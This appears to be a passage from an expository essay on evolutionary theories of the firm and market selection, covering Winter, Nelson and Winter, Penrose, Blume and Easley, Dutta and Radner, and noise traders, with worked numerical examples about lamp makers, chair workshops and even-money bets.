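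Not all economists think this much detail is worthwhile. Paul Krugman argued in 1996 that maximization and equilibrium are a useful fiction for organizing one's thoughts, and noted that evolutionary biologists rely on it too. This seems a fair defense of treating lamp makers as maximizers while the elasticity stays at 5. But it doesn't help us recognize when the fiction will fail, and Winter thinks we should be able to use a good theory of the firm to work out when maximization is a reasonable working assumption.

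### Firms that search only when results are poor

Winter (1971), in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant*, looked for realistic behavior that would still lead an industry to the textbook outcome. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing firm keeps its decision rule while its results meet some target, and searches for a different rule only when they fall short. The Southern companies in Lester's survey answered rather like satisficers, since they reported looking for new efficiencies only after wages went up.

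Satisficing makes selection easier in one respect, because an unsuccessful firm can drop its rule and try another instead of going out of business, while successful firms keep theirs. But an industry of satisficers can stop searching before any firm finds the most profitable rule. The chair workshops all charge 114 dollars and break even at a rent of 1,404 dollars. If breaking even is their target, none of them will ever search for a better price.

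The innovating remnant, a few firms that keep trying new rules even when their results are satisfactory, gets the trade unstuck. Suppose one of these workshops tries charging 110 dollars and makes 96 dollars a week. It opens branches, and the competition for premises drives the rent up towards 1,500. The workshops charging 114 now lose money, so they begin to search as well. If everyone then settled for 110, the trade would get stuck again, so the remnant has to keep experimenting. Eventually some workshop tries 100. The rent can then climb to 1,600, where workshops charging any other price lose money.

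Winter's theorem is that an industry of this kind reaches the competitive outcome in the long run. The argument requires several things to hold together:

- Demand, input prices and the list of possible rules stay fixed, and the list includes the best rule.
- Each firm is too small to influence the market price by itself.
- Profitable firms tend to expand and loss-making firms to contract.
- A firm that meets its target keeps its rule, and one that falls short searches, with some chance of finding any rule on the list.
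- Some firms go on experimenting regardless of their results.

Under these assumptions, every state except the competitive one is temporary. Firms making losses contract or search. If an unused rule would be profitable, the remnant will eventually find it and expand. Once the industry reaches the competitive outcome, it stays there because no firm is making a loss and no unused rule would be profitable. The chair trade differs from this textbook case because each workshop sets its own price, but the same reasoning applies.

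The theorem describes where the industry ends up, but getting there could take a very long time. If one workshop a year tries a price at random from the 49 whole-dollar prices between 76 and 124, it will take 49 years on average for anyone to try 100. The chance that someone tries it within ten years is 19%. If the best price changes once a decade, it will usually change again before any workshop has tried it.

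Assuming a remnant is also more demanding than it appears. Once the workshops reach the competitive outcome, every experiment loses money and no workshop has profits to pay for it. Competition would therefore tend to eliminate the firms that made the outcome possible, unless experiments are very cheap or new innovators keep arriving from outside, as Luo's model requires.

Winter's theorem is about prices and quantities in fixed conditions, and it also doesn't imply that the survivors know how to maximize anything. A workshop that reached 100 by trial and error still has to search again when the price of wood rises. His paper ends by considering Schumpeterian competition, in which firms compete by introducing new products and methods. The list of possible rules then keeps growing, and the industry may never reach an equilibrium.

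### Routines, search and selection

Winter developed these ideas with Richard Nelson. Their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) describes firms that seek profit but do not maximize it. At any moment a firm has certain capabilities and decision rules, which Nelson and Winter call routines. Routines are persistent ways of doing things, and they play the role in the theory that genes play in biology.

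They distinguish three kinds of routine, which Tokumaru summarizes. Operating routines govern daily work with the equipment the firm already has, such as how a lamp maker wires a lamp or sets its price. Investment routines govern changes in that equipment, such as opening a shop whenever the bank balance passes a certain level. The third kind modifies the other routines. A company that reviews its methods every time its margin falls follows such a routine, even though nobody can predict what the review will find.

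In the theory, firms' operating routines and market conditions determine each period's output, prices and profits. Firms then grow or shrink according to their profits and investment routines. Some also search for better routines, by trying to invent one or by imitating another firm, and the next period begins with a slightly different population. Nelson and Winter programmed this cycle as a Markov process, in which the state of the industry in one period determines the probabilities of its possible states in the next.

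Their firms can pass on what they learn, which makes the theory partly Lamarckian. The biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held that organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives. A lamp maker that switches to rule B in its fifth year will open its next shop with rule B. Selection and adaptation therefore work together, and an industry's average routine can improve because good firms grow, poor firms change, or both.

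In the simulations, high productivity brought profits, which made further success more likely, so even an industry of many equal-sized firms tended to become concentrated. Concentration increased less when firms put their search effort into imitating instead of innovating, and more when technology advanced quickly. Nelson and Winter's model thus undermines an assumption of Winter's theorem, because selection can turn many small firms into a few large ones, each possibly big enough to influence the market price.

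Copying a successful firm is also hard, because a firm uses many routines but earns a single profit from all of them. Suppose a lamp maker still uses rule A after the elasticity has fallen to 3, but has found a way of wiring lamps that cuts its unit cost from 20 dollars to 18. Rule A gives a price of 22.50 dollars, at which the firm sells about 137 lamps and makes a profit of 617 dollars. A rival that sets the profit-maximizing price but has a unit cost of 20 dollars makes only 579 dollars. As the first firm grows, its bad pricing rule spreads along with its better wiring method. Winter argued in 1991 that a very good solution to one problem can make up for the losses from blunders elsewhere, and that whatever favors copying the firm's overall success will also favor copying the blunders.

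An imitator who understood the lamp business would copy the wiring but not the pricing. But outsiders can see that a company is thriving without seeing why, and many routines depend on skills that employees have never written down. Changing a routine inside a firm is similarly difficult. Tokumaru notes that routines depend on each other, so changing one can force changes in others and produce unintended results. Companies can copy an AI system exactly, which they can't do with a factory.

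### Penrose's objection that firms choose

Edith Penrose attacked the whole approach in 1952, in an article on biological analogies in the theory of the firm. She held that an analogy explains something only if there is reason to believe the two processes have enough in common. In her view firms and organisms do not, because firms are run by people, who have motives. The owner of a lamp maker can change its pricing rule after reading a book, whereas an animal cannot choose to change its genes. She wrote that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them essentially unexplained, and that they make much more sense as people's attempts to achieve something.

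Penrose also thought that Alchian undermined his own argument by letting firms act at random. Competition removes the less successful firms only if some firms are competing, which requires a desire for profit. In the chair trade, the rent rises because newcomers want to earn what the successful workshops earn. If nobody cared about money, nobody would bid for the premises, and a workshop charging 80 dollars could stay in business.

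Penrose's most interesting objection is that uncertainty encourages firms to try to change the conditions of survival, which Alchian treated as something firms face. The lamp makers, for example, could advertise. If they persuade buyers that one brand of lamp is quite unlike another, they may lower the elasticity from 5 to 3 and so change which pricing rule is best. To predict the survivors, an economist would have to foresee all the reactions to the original change and the reactions to those reactions. Penrose thought economists knew far too little to do this.

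Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, finds a political concern in Penrose's article that commentators have consistently overlooked. Penrose worried that talk of natural selection would make the growth of large companies seem inevitable and distract from ethics and public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared a large business to a prize rose that a gardener can grow only by sacrificing the buds around it. Her concern was reasonable, and Manne and Zywicki's defense of corporate bureaucracy is a mild modern example of what she feared. But her concern counts only against careless uses of the theory and doesn't bear on whether competition removes unprofitable firms.

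Alchian replied in 1953 that he had used the biological analogy only to help readers understand, and that his theory would be the same without it. This answers the complaint that firms are not organisms, but it leaves the problem of inheritance, because Winter showed that selection needs persistence even without the analogy. Tokumaru draws the same conclusion and adds that Penrose's criticism heavily influenced Winter's model, in which decision rules provide the continuity that Alchian had left out.

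Selection can operate even when owners choose deliberately, but their choices affect how much it can explain. When rent is negligible, selection takes 33 years to raise rule B's share of the lamp trade from 50% to 60%. If the owners reconsider their pricing every five years, they will do so six times in that period, and the outcome will depend mainly on how they decide. Penrose is concerned with those decisions, and she seems to be right in this case. When competition is fierce enough to ruin a firm within a year or two, owners who reconsider every five years may not get the chance, and Alchian's account is the better guide.

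Penrose herself later softened her position. In 1995 she praised the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics and cited Nelson and Winter's work. Levallois reports that she also told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she no longer took human deliberation for granted as a starting point.

In *Optimisation and Evolution*, Hodgson (1994) reexamined Winter's critique of Friedman, which he thought too few economists knew, and assessed both sides in light of newer evolutionary theory. He described in more detail the circumstances in which selection could favor maximizers, but argued that the meaning of maximizing is neither obvious nor straightforward in an evolutionary setting.

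Among the lamp makers, once the elasticity falls to 3, a firm charging 30 dollars earns more profit each week than one charging 25, but the cheaper firm sells 100 lamps to the other's 58. If satisfied customers come back, the cheaper firm may be larger and richer in ten years. Either firm could be called the maximizer, depending on whether one counts profit over this week or the next decade, and selection would favor whichever grew. It is also unclear whether a firm using rule A was maximizing profit while the elasticity was 5, because it charged the right price every week but would have charged the same price if the elasticity had been 3.

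## Growth out of profits when prices change

Retained earnings are profits that a firm keeps and uses to expand. Simple arithmetic shows how fast they shift an industry toward its better firms.

Suppose two firms own all the capital in an industry and reinvest everything they earn. Firm 1 holds a share s of the capital and earns a return of r₁ each period, while firm 2 earns r₂. In the next period, firm 1's share is

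s′ = s(1 + r₁) / [s(1 + r₁) + (1 − s)(1 + r₂)]

The numerator is firm 1's new capital and the denominator is the new total. With returns of 10% and 8%, a firm that starts with 1% of the capital has 1.02% a period later. To see how long the rest of the climb takes, it's easier to follow the ratio of firm 1's capital to firm 2's, which grows by a factor of (1 + r₁)/(1 + r₂) every period. Here the factor is 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185. Going from 1% of the capital to 99% means going from a ratio of 1:99 to 99:1, which is a 9,801-fold increase, so it takes

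ln 9,801 / ln 1.0185 ≈ 500 periods

After 100 periods, the better firm has only 6% of the capital. If it earned 50% instead of 10%, it would need about 28 periods to reach 99%.

If a period is a year, 28 periods fit within one manager's working life, but business conditions change long before 500 periods pass. Growth out of profits can therefore remove large mistakes fairly quickly but will have little effect on small ones. *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions* (Moll 2014) finds a related trade-off in a model where producers can borrow only against collateral. When productivity differences between producers persist, the economy eventually loses little from misallocated capital, but it takes a long time to reach that point.

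The equation also assumes that both owners reinvest everything. If the owner of the firm that earns 10% spends more than a fifth of the profit, that firm grows more slowly than a rival that earns 8% and reinvests all of it. A theory of selection therefore has to explain how much owners save.

### An economy without lending

Blume and Easley built such a theory in 2002. Their model economy has workers and capitalists. Each period, workers sell the inputs they own, such as labor, and spend what they earn. Each capitalist owns one firm. Turning inputs into goods takes one period and nobody can lend or borrow, so capitalists have to pay for today's inputs with money from the last round of sales.

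Ruling out all lending is drastic, but real firms rely heavily on their own money. Beker (2007), in *Retained Earnings Dynamic, Internal Promotions and Walrasian Equilibrium*, quotes the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale's finding that retained earnings were the most important source of funds in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany.

In Blume and Easley's model, a firm's decision rule determines its production plan from current prices, next period's prices and the money available. One possible rule is to choose the plan that brings in the most revenue for that money, which is what maximizing profit means for a firm that cannot borrow. Other firms may follow worse rules. The owners foresee all prices correctly and save optimally given their firm's rule. It is odd to assume that owners who save so well would be passive about running their firms, but this isolates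 the effect of the rule.

How much an owner saves depends on the discount factor β, a number below one that measures patience. An owner with a β of 0.95 gives satisfaction in the next period 95% of the weight of the same satisfaction now. Let R be the revenue that one more dollar of investment would bring in next period. Theorem 3.1 compares two capitalists, h and k. If

[β_k R_k(1) / β_h R_h(1)] × [β_k R_k(2) / β_h R_h(2)] × … × [β_k R_k(t) / β_h R_h(t)] → 0

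as t increases, then k's consumption and k's share of all capital both shrink to zero. With equal patience and returns of 8% and 10%, each term is 1.08/1.10, and the product does go to zero. But suppose the owner earning 10% has a β of 0.94 and the owner earning 8% has a β of 0.97. Then βR is 1.034 for the first and 1.048 for the second, and the more profitable firm disappears.

The proof starts from the choice between spending a dollar and investing it. An owner who is saving the right amount cannot gain by shifting a dollar either way, so

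value of a dollar spent now = β × R × value of a dollar spent next period

When βR is high, the owner postpones spending until an extra dollar is worth much less later than now. Applying this equation to both owners in every period shows that the long product above equals, up to a constant, the value of an extra dollar to h divided by its value to k. If the product goes to zero, so does this ratio. The economy's fixed supply of inputs limits how much h can consume, so the value of an extra dollar to h can't fall toward zero. Its value to k must therefore grow without limit, which in the model happens only as k's consumption falls to zero. k also can't keep a substantial amount of capital in the meantime, because k would do better to spend it.

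So k chooses to run down the firm because it is a poor investment, and never goes bankrupt or makes a mistake about saving.

Three corollaries make the theorem easier to apply. If h maximizes profit and k's firm does not have increasing returns to investment, one can replace R with the average return on investment, which is easier to observe. If the owners are equally patient, k disappears when, for some fixed a > 1, h's firm would always earn at least as much revenue as k's from any given sum, and infinitely often more than a times as much. If both firms maximize profit and their cumulative returns stay within a fixed ratio of each other, the less patient owner disappears.

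Selection drives out the lamp makers that use rule A only if conditions in which the rule fails to maximize profit recur "infinitely often". If the elasticity of demand moved away from 5 for a decade and then returned for good, these firms would fall somewhat behind their competitors during that decade but no further afterwards. A firm that is the only producer of some good is safe with any rule, because its price would rise without limit as its output shrank.

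Within these limits, Friedman's claim about firms holds. Among firms that use the same technology and have equally patient owners, only the most profitable survive. But the model leaves out chance. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that when profits are random, the rules with the best odds of survival are not the ones that maximize expected profit.

### When growth changes the prices

Friedman's argument also requires the surviving firms to produce the textbook outcome. Nelson and Winter had obtained such an outcome in a model. Blume and Easley point out in their 2007 survey that, in this model, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. Under those conditions, one kind of firm is the fittest whatever the others do. But a growing firm sells more, and selling more usually lowers the price. According to HET Website's *The Maximization Debates*, the economist Israel Kirzner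 made this objection to Alchian and Becker in 1962. Kirzner argued that prices result from what firms do, so firms behaving "wrongly" might go on making profits.

Blume and Easley's first example has just two firms, both maximizing profit, with equally patient owners. Call the two goods lamps and bulbs. From one unit of labor, firm 1 makes 1 lamp and 0.1 bulbs, and firm 2 makes 0.001 lamps and 1 bulb. Consumers want the goods together, and the relative price depends on relative output:

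price of a lamp / price of a bulb = (lamps / bulbs)^(ρ − 1)

The number ρ describes consumers' tastes. If ρ is −3, the exponent is −4, so when the output of lamps rises by 1% relative to bulbs, their relative price falls by about 4%.

In the only competitive equilibrium with these tastes, firm 1 has 53.3% of the capital and a lamp costs 90% as much as a bulb. If firm 1 has 60% instead, lamps are so plentiful that one costs only 34% as much as a bulb. Firm 1 makes a large loss, and its share falls to 40%. Lamps then become scarce and very profitable, so its share jumps to 81%, and over the next three periods it goes to 33%, 91% and 51%. The share never settles. The owners foresee every crash, but they have nowhere else to invest, and with the preferences in this example they always reinvest the same fraction of their revenue.

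Whether this happens depends on how strongly prices react. If ρ is above −1.49, meaning that a 1% change in relative output moves the relative price by less than about 2.5%, firm 1's share converges to its equilibrium value. Just below that threshold, the economy alternates between two states. As ρ falls further, the cycle doubles to four states and keeps doubling until the movement becomes chaotic. The two firms keep making the wrong mix of goods, even though neither wastes labor or makes any other mistake that selection could correct.

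The results get worse with more firms. Blume and Easley's second example has four, and firms 3 and 4 are inefficient because the same labor, suitably divided between firms 1 and 2, would produce more of both goods. To see how they can still survive, suppose labor costs a dollar a unit and compare two price patterns. In the first, lamps always sell for about 90 cents and bulbs for about 95 cents. In the second, lamps sell for 2 dollars and bulbs for 20 cents in one period, and the two prices swap in the next.

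| Firm | Output from one unit of labor | $1 after two periods, steady prices | $1 after two periods, swinging prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 lamp, 0.1 bulbs | $1.00 | $0.81 |
| 2 | 0.05 lamps, 1 bulb | $1.00 | $0.60 |
| 3 | 0.9 lamps, 0.15 bulbs | $0.92 | $0.88 |
| 4 | 0.3 lamps, 0.7 bulbs | $0.88 | $1.08 |

Firm 4 goes from worst to best. It never has a very good period, but its mixed output protects it from very bad ones. A firm that loses most of its capital in one period needs an enormous return in the next to recover.

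I chose those prices for illustration.

In Blume and Easley's simulations, the firms' own growth causes the price swings. Firm 4 begins to survive when ρ falls below −1.778, and only the two inefficient firms survive when ρ is below about −7.64. At −7.64, a 1% change in relative output moves the relative price by almost 9%, so the second result requires goods that people use in nearly fixed proportions. Firm 4 can survive even when the goods are much easier to substitute for each other.

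Firms 3 and 4 do not need to maximize profit for this to happen. Theorem 3.1 protects a maximizer only against a rival that consistently does worse, and neither firm 1 nor firm 2 consistently does better than firm 4. If firms 1 and 2 merged and divided their capital sensibly, the merged firm would consistently do better and would drive the others out. Without a merger, an efficient newcomer can fail. Blume and Easley simulate an economy with only firms 3 and 4 and strongly complementary goods, in which an entrepreneur discovers firm 1's technology. The entrepreneur loses everything, even when starting with a third of all the capital.

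The lamp and bulb economy vindicates Koopmans's argument, in *Three Essays on the State of Economic Science* (1957), that economists should start from selection instead of assuming maximization. The two starting points lead to different predictions there, even though every firm maximizes profit. An economist who assumes a competitive equilibrium of profit maximizers will predict steady prices and an efficient mix of goods, while one who models the growth of firms will predict cycles. Blume and Easley therefore called Koopmans's critique correct.

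The shortcut does work in their model if the economy settles down. They prove that a steady state is a competitive equilibrium if firms of every technology are active in it, or if the economy returns to it after a small disturbance. They think letting firms learn would not make the shortcut work in other cases, because firms that have already learned to maximize can still fail to coordinate their investment.

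Beker shows that settling down is not always enough once the labor market is more realistic. In the model, firms train some of their junior workers and promote them to better-paid jobs. Suppose promotion raises pay by 200 dollars a week, and workers expect a 40% chance of it at a fast-growing firm and 10% at a slow one. Ignoring the delay, they will accept up to 60 dollars a week less to start at the fast-growing firm. The lower wage bill then helps that firm grow and promote as many people as the workers expected. An inefficient firm can come to dominate the industry in this way, even as profits fall to zero and nearly all workers in the same job end up on the same wage, which makes the industry look like a textbook competitive market.

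### Adding investors

A market for capital might solve these problems, since investors could move money out of lamps before the price fell. Blume and Easley therefore extend their model to let people make loans and capitalists invest in any firm. If every investor forecasts correctly, and each technology has at least one profit-maximizing firm, money goes only to firms with the highest return. The economy is then in competitive equilibrium from the start, and firms that don't maximize never open, but this results from the investors' foresight rather than from selection.

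Selection matters only if some investors are mistaken, and then what happens to a bad firm depends on what happens to the people who finance it. Blume and Easley return to the two-firm example with ρ at −3 and add a wasteful firm that produces 20% less than firm 2 from the same labor. One investor always puts 87.5% of their savings into firm 1 and the rest into the wasteful firm. The other expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational. Firms 1 and 2 would pay the same return at those prices, so this investor is indifferent between them. Blume and Easley assume that the investor divides the money between the two in a proportion that depends on the investor's wealth.

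The second investor takes over the economy only if they start with more than about 99.94% of the wealth. If they start with a little less, they put too little into firm 1, which makes it unusually profitable. The mistaken investor has most of their money in firm 1 and gains more from it than they lose on the wasteful firm. The mistaken investor's share of the wealth ends up fluctuating between 29% and 62%, and an eighth of their savings finances waste. The example proves that bad firms can survive this way, but not that they usually do, because Blume and Easley picked the division rule, and similar rules would let the second investor win from any starting point.

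An investor who always forecast correctly, whatever others did, would fare better. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, such an investor gradually displaces one who backs only non-maximizing firms. But this requires extraordinary foresight. If the mistaken investor moves all their money from one good firm to another every thirteenth period, the rational one must make an exactly offsetting move at the same moment. Blume and Easley object that assuming such an investor exists leaves unexplained how anyone could become so well adapted to everyone else's errors.

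## Why maximizing expected profit can lead to bankruptcy

The capitalists in Blume and Easley's model foresee every price. Real firms face risk, which can make the behavior with the highest average profit the least likely to survive.

Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly, at even money, on an event that happens 60% of the time. Each dollar staked earns 20 cents on average, so staking everything in every round maximizes expected wealth. After ten rounds, the gambler has on average 6.2 times the starting money, but this average comes from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting money and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

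A gambler who always stakes a fraction f multiplies their money by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. In the long run 60% of the rounds are wins, so wealth grows each round at a rate of

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, where growth is about 2% a round. The Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956, is to stake the fraction that maximizes long-run growth. This is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. The table follows gamblers who start with $100.

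| Share staked each round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

The gambler who stakes 40% never goes bankrupt, but typically ends up with less than they started with. Their average wealth is still huge, almost entirely because of a few very long winning streaks. Someone who cares only about average wealth isn't making a mistake by staking everything. But if many gamblers of each kind play for long enough, those who stake 20% will end up with nearly all the money, even if none of them has ever thought about growth rates.

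### A firm that pays out too much to last

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a similar problem for firms. In their model, a firm's stock of capital rises or falls with its random earnings and falls when it pays its owners. The firm fails if its capital reaches zero.

The result depends on what "profit" means. If profit meant earnings, a maximizing manager would never pay anything out, because payouts would only make the firm fail sooner, and investors would never get a return. Dutta and Radner therefore define profit as the expected value of all future payouts, discounted at the market rate of interest. They acknowledge that in a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model, where profit means earnings, the market would have to select maximizers.

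Under this definition, the manager has to decide whether to pay out the next dollar or keep it. When the firm is close to failure, a dollar kept is worth more than a dollar paid out, because it protects all later payouts. As capital accumulates, this protection matters less and extra capital earns less, until at some level b* the two are worth the same. The best policy is to pay out nothing while capital is below b* and to pay out any capital above b*.

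So the firm's capital never exceeds b*. Each time it reaches that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe it out before it returns to b*. The firm faces this risk repeatedly, so it eventually fails with probability one, and Dutta and Radner prove that the expected time to failure is finite. A manager who can choose between projects also takes more risk as the firm gets richer. When capital is near zero, the manager acts as if only survival mattered, but at b* the manager picks the project with the highest average earnings, however risky it is.

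Suppose a workshop has capital of 10, in thousands of dollars, and earns 2 a year on average with a variance of 20, so earnings typically miss the average by about 4.5. At an interest rate of 5%, Dutta and Radner's formulas give a b* of 18.7 and an expected life of 86 years. About one in ten such workshops would last 200 years.

A second workshop has the same capital and earnings but pays out a steady 1 a year, half of what it earns on average. The other half is its net drift, the average amount by which its capital grows each year. Its chance of ever failing is

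exp(−2 × net drift × capital / variance) = exp(−2 × 1 × 10 / 20) = e^(−1) ≈ 37%

The other 63% of such workshops survive forever. Most failures happen early, because a workshop's capital tends to grow without limit, and more capital takes a longer run of losses to exhaust. Once the capital reaches 50, the chance of ever failing is below 1%.

### Who would fund the survivor

The second workshop is the worse investment because its expected payouts are worth 14.9 today, against 30.4 for the first. It can still attract money. If opening a workshop costs 2 on top of the initial capital of 10, investors expect to get back $1.24 in present value for every dollar they put in. They will accept this if their other opportunities pay $1.20.

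Dutta and Radner think investors normally fund some firms that don't maximize profit. Firms differ in how productive they are, and competition for funds forces only the least productive firms that get funding to maximize profit. A more productive firm can fall short of its maximum and still match the market return. Investors would fund only maximizers if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. If copying takes any time, some non-maximizers get funding in the meantime.

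Maximizers eventually become a tiny share of workshops even if new ones keep opening. If one workshop of each kind opens every year, the number of maximizers levels off at about 86, when failures balance openings, while the number of workshops that will never fail grows by about 63 a century without limit. The workshops that never fail need not hold most of the wealth, however. Dutta and Radner mention a related model by Dutta and Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate the population, but the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth. Whether selection favors maximizers in that model depends on whether one measures their share of firms or their share of wealth.

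One objection is that investors would rescue a good business that ran out of cash. Reviving the first workshop after a failure takes 10 in new capital and yields a firm worth 30.4, so a rescue is profitable unless legal fees and other costs exceed about 20. Dutta and Radner accept that investors would repeatedly rescue a firm with low refinancing costs, but reply that if every rescue costs more than the last, investors will eventually prefer to scrap the firm. They also note that shareholders who know less than the manager about the manager's ability or actions may have good reason to dismiss anyone whose losses grow too large. Both replies are plausible, but they make the certainty of failure depend on how expensive rescues become, which the basic model assumes.

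Takeovers could undermine the other half of the result, that a firm has a chance of lasting forever. The surviving workshop accumulates more and more cash, and an outsider could buy it and pay the cash out. Dutta and Radner say that the risk of a takeover may limit hoarding but not end it, because a takeover is expensive and can destroy what the current managers know. If takeovers did impose a ceiling on capital, every workshop would eventually fail, but its expected life would rise exponentially with the ceiling. With a ceiling of 40 instead of 18.7, a workshop that pays out nothing until it reaches the ceiling lasts about 6,400 years on average. A firm can last forever only if its capital can grow without limit, but even with a ceiling, firms that keep a larger reserve than profit maximization calls for can last far longer.

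### Investors with the right forecast and the wrong stake

Economists have also used the selection argument to defend the idea that financial markets set sensible prices. On this view, investors with poor forecasts lose their money to investors with good ones, until prices reflect only the good forecasts. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) review the work that tested this reasoning, including their own 1992 paper.

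That paper treated investors as fixed rules for saving and for dividing savings among assets. The market selects the rule under which an investor's share of total wealth is expected to grow fastest. When everyone saves the same fraction, this is the Kelly rule combined with correct beliefs. But Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows that rule, the richest investors need not be the ones who predict best.

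In the even-money bet, one investor knows that the chance of winning is 60% and gets satisfaction in proportion to the square root of their wealth. To maximize expected satisfaction in each round, this investor stakes 38% of their wealth, which gives long-run growth of only 0.1% a round. Another investor wrongly thinks the chance is 55% and follows the Kelly rule, staking 10% and growing by 1.5% a round. The second investor ends up with nearly all the money, even though the first was right about the odds and chose the best stake for their own preferences.

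### When accurate beliefs win

Sandroni's paper and *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) reached a conclusion more favorable to the selection argument. In both models, investors choose how much to save, and markets are complete, meaning that investors can trade a claim on every possible outcome at every date. If everyone is equally patient and somebody has correct beliefs, investors whose beliefs stay wrong lose everything in the long run, whatever anyone's attitude to risk.

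The simplest such claim is a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow. Suppose that it rains on 60% of days. Investor 1 believes this, while investor 2 thinks the chance is 50%. Each wants to consume more in the futures they consider likely, so they trade until

value of a dollar to 2 / value of a dollar to 1 = constant × (β₁/β₂)^t × p₁/p₂

Here the β's are the discount factors, t is the number of days elapsed, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that investors 1 and 2 originally gave to the weather that occurred. After 100 days with 60 days of rain, p₁ is 7.5 times p₂. If the investors are equally patient, the right-hand side tends to grow without limit. As in Blume and Easley's theorem about firms, the value of an extra dollar to investor 2 must then rise without limit, so investor 2's consumption shrinks to zero. The investors' attitudes to risk affect how fast this happens, but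 not whether it happens.

If both investors have logarithmic tastes, they follow the Kelly rule, and the ticket's price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. At equal wealth, it costs 55 cents. The ratio of investor 1's wealth to investor 2's rises by 20% when it rains and falls by 20% when it stays dry. These are the gains and losses of the gambler who stakes 20%, so the ratio grows by 2% a day on average, and investor 1 should hold 99% of the total wealth after about 230 days. The ratio changes exactly as the odds between two theories do under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. As investor 1's share grows, the price approaches 60 cents, which matches the 60% chance of rain, although neither investor has changed their mind.

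A patient investor with wrong beliefs can drive out a less patient one with correct beliefs. Blume and Easley give each investor a survival index, ln β − D, where β measures the investor's patience and D measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth. Any investor whose index is below the highest one disappears from the market. D is 0.02 for investor 2, the growth rate from the last paragraph, and zero for investor 1. If β is 0.98 for investor 2 and 0.95 for investor 1, their indices are −0.040 and −0.051. Investor 2 takes over despite having the wrong forecast, and the price of the ticket settles at 50 cents when it should be 60.

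Selection can also make prices worse when nobody is right. Suppose two equally patient and equally rich investors put the chance of rain at 50% and 70%. Their errors cancel out, and the ticket costs 60 cents, which matches the true chance of rain. But D is 0.020 for the first investor and 0.023 for the second, so the first slowly accumulates almost all the wealth and the price drifts down to 50 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that selecting the most accurate investor removes any accuracy that prices gained from opposite biases cancelling out.

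An investor who starts by considering a wider range of theories has more quantities to estimate and so learns more slowly. Blume and Easley show that this small delay is enough for the market to eliminate that investor, even when all investors eventually learn the truth.

The theorem also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds. In an economy that grows fast enough, tastes matter again. Another assumption is that the truth doesn't depend on what investors believe. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) drops this assumption and gives an example in which two investors hold opposite beliefs about which of two outcomes is more likely. The outcome that the richer investor expects becomes the more likely one. An investor who gets ahead early therefore becomes right by being richer, and this tends to increase their wealth further.

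Incomplete markets cause the most serious trouble for the market selection argument. Blume and Easley describe two equally patient investors who can buy only one asset, which doubles their money each period. The realist knows this, but the optimist thinks it triples their money. With the preferences in the example, the realist saves 25% of their wealth each period, and the optimist saves 37.5% because they expect a higher return. Both earn the same actual return, so the optimist's wealth grows by half each period relative to the realist's. If they start with equal wealth, the realist has only 2.5% of their combined wealth after nine periods.

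The realist can't profit from the optimist's error because no asset allows a bet against it. Blume and Easley admit that they contrived the example, which requires both investors to be extremely impatient. But it still shows where the selection argument fails. The error leads the optimist to save too much and get rich, while the realist makes no mistake and is happy to spend the money early.

### Overconfident traders

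De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) had already argued, in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, that investors with wrong beliefs could prosper. They studied noise traders, who treat worthless signals as real information. In their model, two assets pay the same certain dividend. One has a fixed price, and the other's price moves with the noise traders' mood. Rational investors can see when the second asset is too cheap, but they have to sell it one period later, when it may be cheaper still. They therefore buy cautiously, and the price tends to stay low enough to compensate holders for this risk.

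Noise traders who are optimistic on average hold more of the risky asset, so they collect more of this compensation for a risk that their own moods create. They lose some of the gain because their optimism raises the price they pay and because they tend to buy most when other noise traders are also buying. Moderately optimistic noise traders can still earn more on average than rational investors, but the extra risk gives them lower expected utility. De Long and colleagues warned against reading too much into the higher average returns, because a trader with high expected wealth may be almost certain to end up poor. The gambler who stakes 40% is in this position.

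*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) showed that, in the long run, traders who misjudge risk can come to hold a large share of all wealth with a probability close to one, provided that their trades don't affect prices. The even-money bet suggests how. A cautious investor who knows the odds might stake only 10%. An equally cautious investor who wrongly thinks the chance of winning is 69% would stake about 20%, which is the Kelly stake. Overconfidence can therefore offset caution, though that caution is excessive only if the goal is growth.

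Blume and Easley object that traders who come to own most of a market must affect its prices, and that rational investors could then take advantage of them. They also reject the argument that noise traders as a group can grow richer even if individual noise traders fail. Suppose a thousand gamblers each stake everything, round after round, on separate bets with a 60% chance of doubling their money and a 40% chance of losing it all. After ten rounds, on average, about six gamblers remain and the group has 6.2 times its original wealth. After twenty rounds, there is a 96% chance that nobody is left. The group can look successful for a while because it is large, but any fixed number of gamblers will eventually lose everything.

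That criticism applies to selection through the traders' own wealth. The 1990 paper also considered selection through imitation, as when a pension fund looks for a new money manager. If new investors copy whichever strategy recently earned the higher return, noise traders need not die out, and their expected long-run share of the market stays above zero when dividends are also risky and new investors switch slowly enough. If new investors instead copy the strategy that gave its followers more utility, so that a large loss counts for more than an equal gain, the noise traders' influence necessarily declines.

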